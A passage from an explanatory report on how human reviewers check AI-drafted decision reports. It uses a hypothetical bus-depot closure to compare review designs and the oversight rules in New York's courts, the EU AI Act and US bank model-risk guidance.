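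In one scenario, a taxi driver chooses the route with the better record and gets stuck behind a truck. Without AI, a bad journey made people 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time. With the chatbot that gave answers, the effect was 10 points, significantly smaller than with the chatbot that encouraged reflection. In another scenario, people had already paid for a hotel meeting room when a better room became available for free. Without AI, people were 29 points more likely to keep the hotel room if they had made a large non-refundable payment rather than a small deposit. The chatbot that gave answers reduced this effect to 16 points, while the one that encouraged reflection did not change it significantly.

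The reflective version did better on a moral dilemma about killing one person to save five. It made people's answers to two forms of the dilemma more consistent, at least when they saw the milder form first. The dilemma had no right answer, so reflection may be more useful for judgments than for mistakes that an AI can correct, but one dilemma is too little evidence to rely on.

Only 65% of the people assigned to the reflective chatbot finished, compared with 70% for the chatbot that gave answers and 94% for the group without AI. Those who finished may have been unusually patient, which makes all of these comparisons less reliable. When BIT later gave everyone two similar scenarios without AI, the groups didn't differ significantly, so there was no sign that the chatbots had taught people to avoid the biases.

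### Settling the question before the draft exists

The board could avoid some of these problems by approving the question before the AI system drafts anything. Members would see one page with the city's aim, the measure of success and the options to investigate. A member who knows that another operator needs parking could add sharing to the options in one sentence. The same suggestion could delay the vote by months if it came after the system had written 40 pages about closure.

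Consult's users do something similar when they approve its themes, and Aghion and Tirole's model also supports early involvement. But neither shows that boards would choose better options this way.

The extra meeting takes time, and members may know too little at that stage to suggest anything useful. Approving the framing could also make it harder to reopen. A member who agreed in March that the question was which depot to close may not want to say in June that it was the wrong question. The board should therefore be able to add an option later if the evidence suggests one.

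For reports that already exist, the drafter can at least print the original instruction on the first page. A reviewer who reads "Which depot should the city close, and how much would that save?" can see that the question already assumed a closure. A short list of rejected options, with reasons, would also help, as would the first draft, in which the forecast was still "about 3%".

Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who make students log each decision to use AI output, with a reason of 50 to 75 words. They also cite a study in which students who kept similar logs came to write more fluently and rate their own critical thinking more highly. Those students had also been taught how to work with AI, so the logs may have contributed nothing to these changes. A full log is easy to ignore because it is long. At 75 words each, 200 decisions would produce 15,000 words, probably more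 than the package itself. The reviewer therefore needs a one-page extract, with the rest available on request.

### Giving somebody the job of objecting

Even a reviewer with a good objection may not want to delay a popular recommendation. An assigned devil's advocate has permission to do so, because their job is to argue against the proposal. This design addresses the reviewer's standing to object, which most of the others do not.

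The board may discount the objections because it asked for them. An advocate who only has to find something wrong may also stop at errors in the arithmetic. It would be better to have her argue for keeping depot A open, since she would then have to find another use for it. She would need the ridership files, a place on the agenda and a rule that the drafter must answer her in writing before the vote.

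The board could also hold the reviewer accountable for her process: which assumptions she identified, what she checked and why she accepted the rest. This would be more practical than holding her accountable for accuracy, because nobody will know for ten years whether the 3% was right, and the small payments in Marcoccia and colleagues' and Beck and colleagues' experiments changed behaviour only a little or not at all. Tao and colleagues' result offers some support for asking reviewers to explain their process, but their students gave thin reasons, which suggests that someone would have to read the answers and send back the empty ones.

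### Planting faults to measure reviewers

An organisation can test whether these changes help its own reviewers by giving them some reports with planted faults and some that are sound. Both kinds are needed because, as Williams points out, one has to know how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output for a given tool and task. He also argues that legal institutions respond to missing evidence by adding procedure, such as training and checklists. A test with planted faults would supply some of that evidence.

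Suppose someone plants 20 faults in old depot packages and the reviewers find 12. They found 60%, but with so few planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If they also find 6 faults that nobody planted, a rough estimate is that the packages contained 10 such faults (6 ÷ 0.6) and the reviewers missed 4.

That estimate assumes that the genuine faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. If reviewers find only 30% of genuine faults, the six they found came from a total of 20, and they missed 14. A test made up mostly of arithmetic errors, which are easy to find, would therefore make the review look much better than it is. The test can also include omissions, which are easy to plant. Someone can delete the shared depot option from a package that includes it and see whether any reviewer asks about it.

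A fault planted in an old package can't reach a real vote. If the organisation uses live packages, somebody has to list the planted faults and remove them before the board decides. Planting faults in live packages could keep reviewers alert, especially if the organisation pays them for each fault they catch, as Yin and colleagues propose. But reviewers will learn to look for the kinds of fault they are paid to find.

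### Ranking the designs

This ranking puts the designs with the strongest evidence first. The last column shows whether each design mainly helps the reviewer see the assumption, get evidence against it, or have the time and standing to change the decision.

| Design | Evidence that it helps | What the test used | Condition served |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written reason for each acceptance and rejection | Clear gain in one randomised trial (Tao and colleagues) | Flawed suggestions on students' own work | Seeing it |
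| Links to sources | Gain in one preregistered experiment (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | Factual questions | Evidence |
| Evidence for and against several options | One gain (*From Evidence to Decision*), one null result (Kornowicz) | Predictions with known answers | Seeing it, evidence |
| Naming the assumptions | Better than another prompt, unclear against none (Ghosh and colleagues) | Faulty plans and drafts | Seeing it |
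| Figures the reviewer can edit | No significant gain, but only 18 people (Kazemitabaar and colleagues) | Bad assumptions about data | Evidence |
| Delaying the AI's advice | Less overreliance, no better performance (Kornowicz, on Buçinca and colleagues) | Right-or-wrong advice | Seeing it |
| Flip values, the original instruction and a record of rejected options | Arithmetic and reasoning | No direct test | Seeing it, evidence |
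| Writing down one's own view first | Indirect, from reviewers who already knew the subject | No direct test | Seeing it |
| Approving the question first, or assigning someone to object | Reasoning, with some support from a model for early involvement | No direct test | Time and standing |

Planted faults aren't in the ranking because they mainly measure how well the other designs work.

The designs at the top of the table help with faults that a reader can find by looking harder at the page or following a link. None of the designs in the top half gives the reviewer more time or influence, and written reasons use up some of the time she has. A transport board could still reasonably start near the bottom. Printing the original instruction and the flip value takes almost no work, and approving the question first takes one meeting. Of these designs, early approval is the most likely to get the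 shared depot considered before the city has paid for a report about closing it.

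## What do laws and professional rules require of the reviewer?

The rules on human review in New York's courts, the EU's AI Act and US bank supervision would not require the transport board's reviewer to question the 3% fall in ridership. New York's model rule requires a person to check the document, and the AI Act requires that a person be able to overrule the system. The bank guidance describes people who can challenge the assumptions, but banks don't have to follow it.

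| Rule | What a person must do or be able to do | Force in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's model court rule | Review the filing and make sure it contains nothing invented | Binding where a judge has adopted it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system, and disregard or reverse its output | Law, but applies only from December 2027 |
| US guidance on bank models | Challenge a model's design and assumptions, and get changes made | Not enforceable, and excludes generative AI |

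### Signing that someone has checked

In March 2026, New York's court system adopted a policy on AI in court filings, as Williams explains. The policy includes a model rule that individual judges can adopt. Under that rule, anyone who files a document drafted with AI must "carefully review" it and ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". By signing the document, they certify that they did so, and a court can penalise them if they didn't. The same duties apply to people without a lawyer, who are the least able to check.

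The ban on invented material addresses errors that can be checked. A lawyer who looks up every case can comply with it even if her argument rests on a weak assumption. Her general duty of competence may cover weak assumptions, but it offers little guidance on how to look for them. A written duty also doesn't guarantee that lawyers will check. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed invented material.

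Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier tests of the tool give her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". This is sensible, and Lijo's model of checking supports much the same approach. But she needs to know how often the tool fails at that particular task, and Williams finds no body of evidence from which she could learn this. If a tool has summarised short documents well, she may wrongly trust it to draft arguments from long ones.

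An advisory committee of the New York courts tells judges that they may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. The depot package shows how hard it is to separate the two. While drafting, the AI system used three years of ridership counts instead of ten, a judgment that decided the recommendation.

### The power to overrule the system

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a web page with the amended text, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate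 and proportionate".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets reviewers reverse an AI system's recommendations but does not oblige them to use that power, so a reviewer may still approve every recommendation. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a person in camera footage. An organisation may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

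Article 14 would give the depot reviewer some of the authority she needs to change the decision. The duty to make output interpretable, if read generously, might also require the provider to show that the forecast used only three years of counts. But the text refers to the system's limitations and doesn't mention the assumptions in a particular report.

Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a review, and neither does the model court rule or the bank guidance. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions reduced their hours for each application, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

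Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14, which mentions automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the provider has the duty to make overseers aware of this bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the bias also depends on workload, training and accountability, which the organisation using the system controls. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but Article 14 doesn't oblige it to make them aware of the bias.

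Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will only tell overseers that automation bias exists. In experiments, warnings were among the weakest ways to improve review. Laux and Ruschemeier would rather read Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce the bias in practice, and they want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research.

Even on that reading, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. To show that a reviewer was biased, the regulator would usually need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. The regulator would also have to rule out sensible deference and anchoring, which Article 14 doesn't mention.

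### Which reports the AI Act covers

Most decision reports will probably fall outside these rules. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and their safety components, as well as a list of uses in areas that include education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The list covers critical infrastructure only where the AI system is a safety component.

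A package on whether to close a bus depot doesn't seem to fit any of these. It probably would if it also ranked the drivers for redundancy, because the list covers systems that inform decisions about ending someone's employment. The Act would then apply because of the ranking, even if the 3% forecast contributed more to the drivers losing their jobs.

A provider can also claim an exemption for a listed use. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the conditions, one of which is that the system performs only a "preparatory task" before an assessment. A system that drafts reports may not qualify, even though a person decides afterwards. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's account of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a system meant to produce a specific recommendation may play too decisive a role. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

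The provider also can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft as ruling out an exemption gained "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". For example, if a welfare office uses AI to prepare its files on benefit claims, a system that only indexes the claimant's papers may be exempt, but one that recommends refusing the claim probably isn't, even if an official signs every refusal.

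Many officials will draft with a general-purpose chatbot instead of a specialised system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat such a chatbot as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed high-risk uses. If an authority puts a system that wasn't high-risk to one of those uses, it may take on the provider's duties.

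The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission was still consulting on them in July 2026. The EU has postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the draft, older systems are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

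Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law on data protection, already restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If an official approves an AI-drafted refusal of benefits without reading it, there is a good argument that the decision is still solely automated. Article 22 wouldn't help passengers who object to the depot closure, because that decision isn't about an individual.

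### Challenging the assumptions

US bank supervisors have come closest to describing the review that the depot package needs, in their guidance on the statistical models that banks use, for example, to estimate losses on loans. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, defined effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Under this guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), the matching notice from the OCC, another bank regulator, referred to "limitations and assumptions".

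Under this definition, whether criticism counts as effective challenge depends on what it achieves. An analyst who doubts the 3% and writes an excellent memo has not provided effective challenge if the board ignores it.

The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the term but describes challengers as having expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The definition no longer includes incentives, although the guidance mentions them elsewhere as a source of conflicts of interest. I think the old wording was better for this purpose, because independence removes a reason to approve a bad model without giving anyone a reason to search hard for faults.

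In other ways, SR 26-2 would suit the ridership forecast well. It describes a validation, generally before a model's first use, that assesses and documents the main modelling choices, the assumptions and the selection of data. A bank that followed it would have to record why the forecast used three years of counts instead of ten. The bank might also test other rates of decline and find the flip value, but it would be less likely to discover the shared depot. This is because development starts from a statement of the model's purpose, and the validators have no particular reason to ask whether the city should want something else.

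However, SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose their own controls for them. If a bank has a language model write a credit memo around a statistical forecast, the guidance covers the forecast but not how the memo is written or which risks it leaves out. The 2011 guidance had a similar gap, since it covered only methods with quantitative output, though it called for rigorous control of other methods.

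Supervisors also won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow SR 26-2, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon request information on how banks use AI. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The Daily Record (2026) points out that such a request wouldn't create any rules.

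### Do oversight rules legitimise tools that nobody can oversee?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can do harm. A government lets its agencies use an AI system on condition that a person oversees it. If people can't oversee it effectively, the condition prevents few mistakes but makes the system look safe enough to adopt. The reviewer may then take the blame. *Flow-by-Flow* cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person like this, who is held responsible without having meaningful control.

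Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institution would have to justify and evaluate the system, subject to democratic review and approval.

Green's argument applies only partly to New York's model rule. People can check whether a case exists, so requiring them to do so isn't a pretence. The requirement becomes a pretence if a client takes the lawyer's signature as a sign that the reasoning is sound, when it means only that the lawyer accepts responsibility for the filing. The same court system's interim policy for judges and staff is closer to what Green wants. It treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research, instead of relying on someone to catch their mistakes.

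The AI Act partly answers Green's objection, since adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a system and the Act requires oversight in addition to other safeguards. But Article 14 relies heavily on people who can overrule the output. The radiologists who saw wrong AI ratings could also overrule them, but often followed them. A system could comply with Article 14 and still produce recommendations that people approve too readily.

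The bank guidance is the least vulnerable, because it calls for validation before use and includes resulting changes among the measures of a challenge. This is a form of institutional oversight, though not a democratic one. But the guidance excludes generative AI, so it neither legitimises nor restrains AI drafters.

One objection to Green is that people can oversee some things, and that better procedures help. Students, for example, accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to write a reason for each decision. A law requiring written reasons for a report's main assumptions would be more useful than one requiring awareness of automation bias. But the students still accepted too many flawed suggestions for anyone to treat the reviewer as the main safeguard.

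Another objection is that officials make mistakes without AI, so a good system with weak oversight may be better than no system. That may be true of a particular system, but someone has to show it with evidence of how often the system and the officials are wrong. Green's proposal would require the institution to justify the system this way, while a rule that only requires a reviewer would not.

The harder problem for Green is that institutional oversight also depends on people reading reports. An agency's case for adopting an AI system is a decision report, perhaps drafted with AI, and the officials who approve it could overlook its assumptions as the transport board might. But those officials would have months to test the system on reports with known faults, while the depot reviewer has only a weekend.
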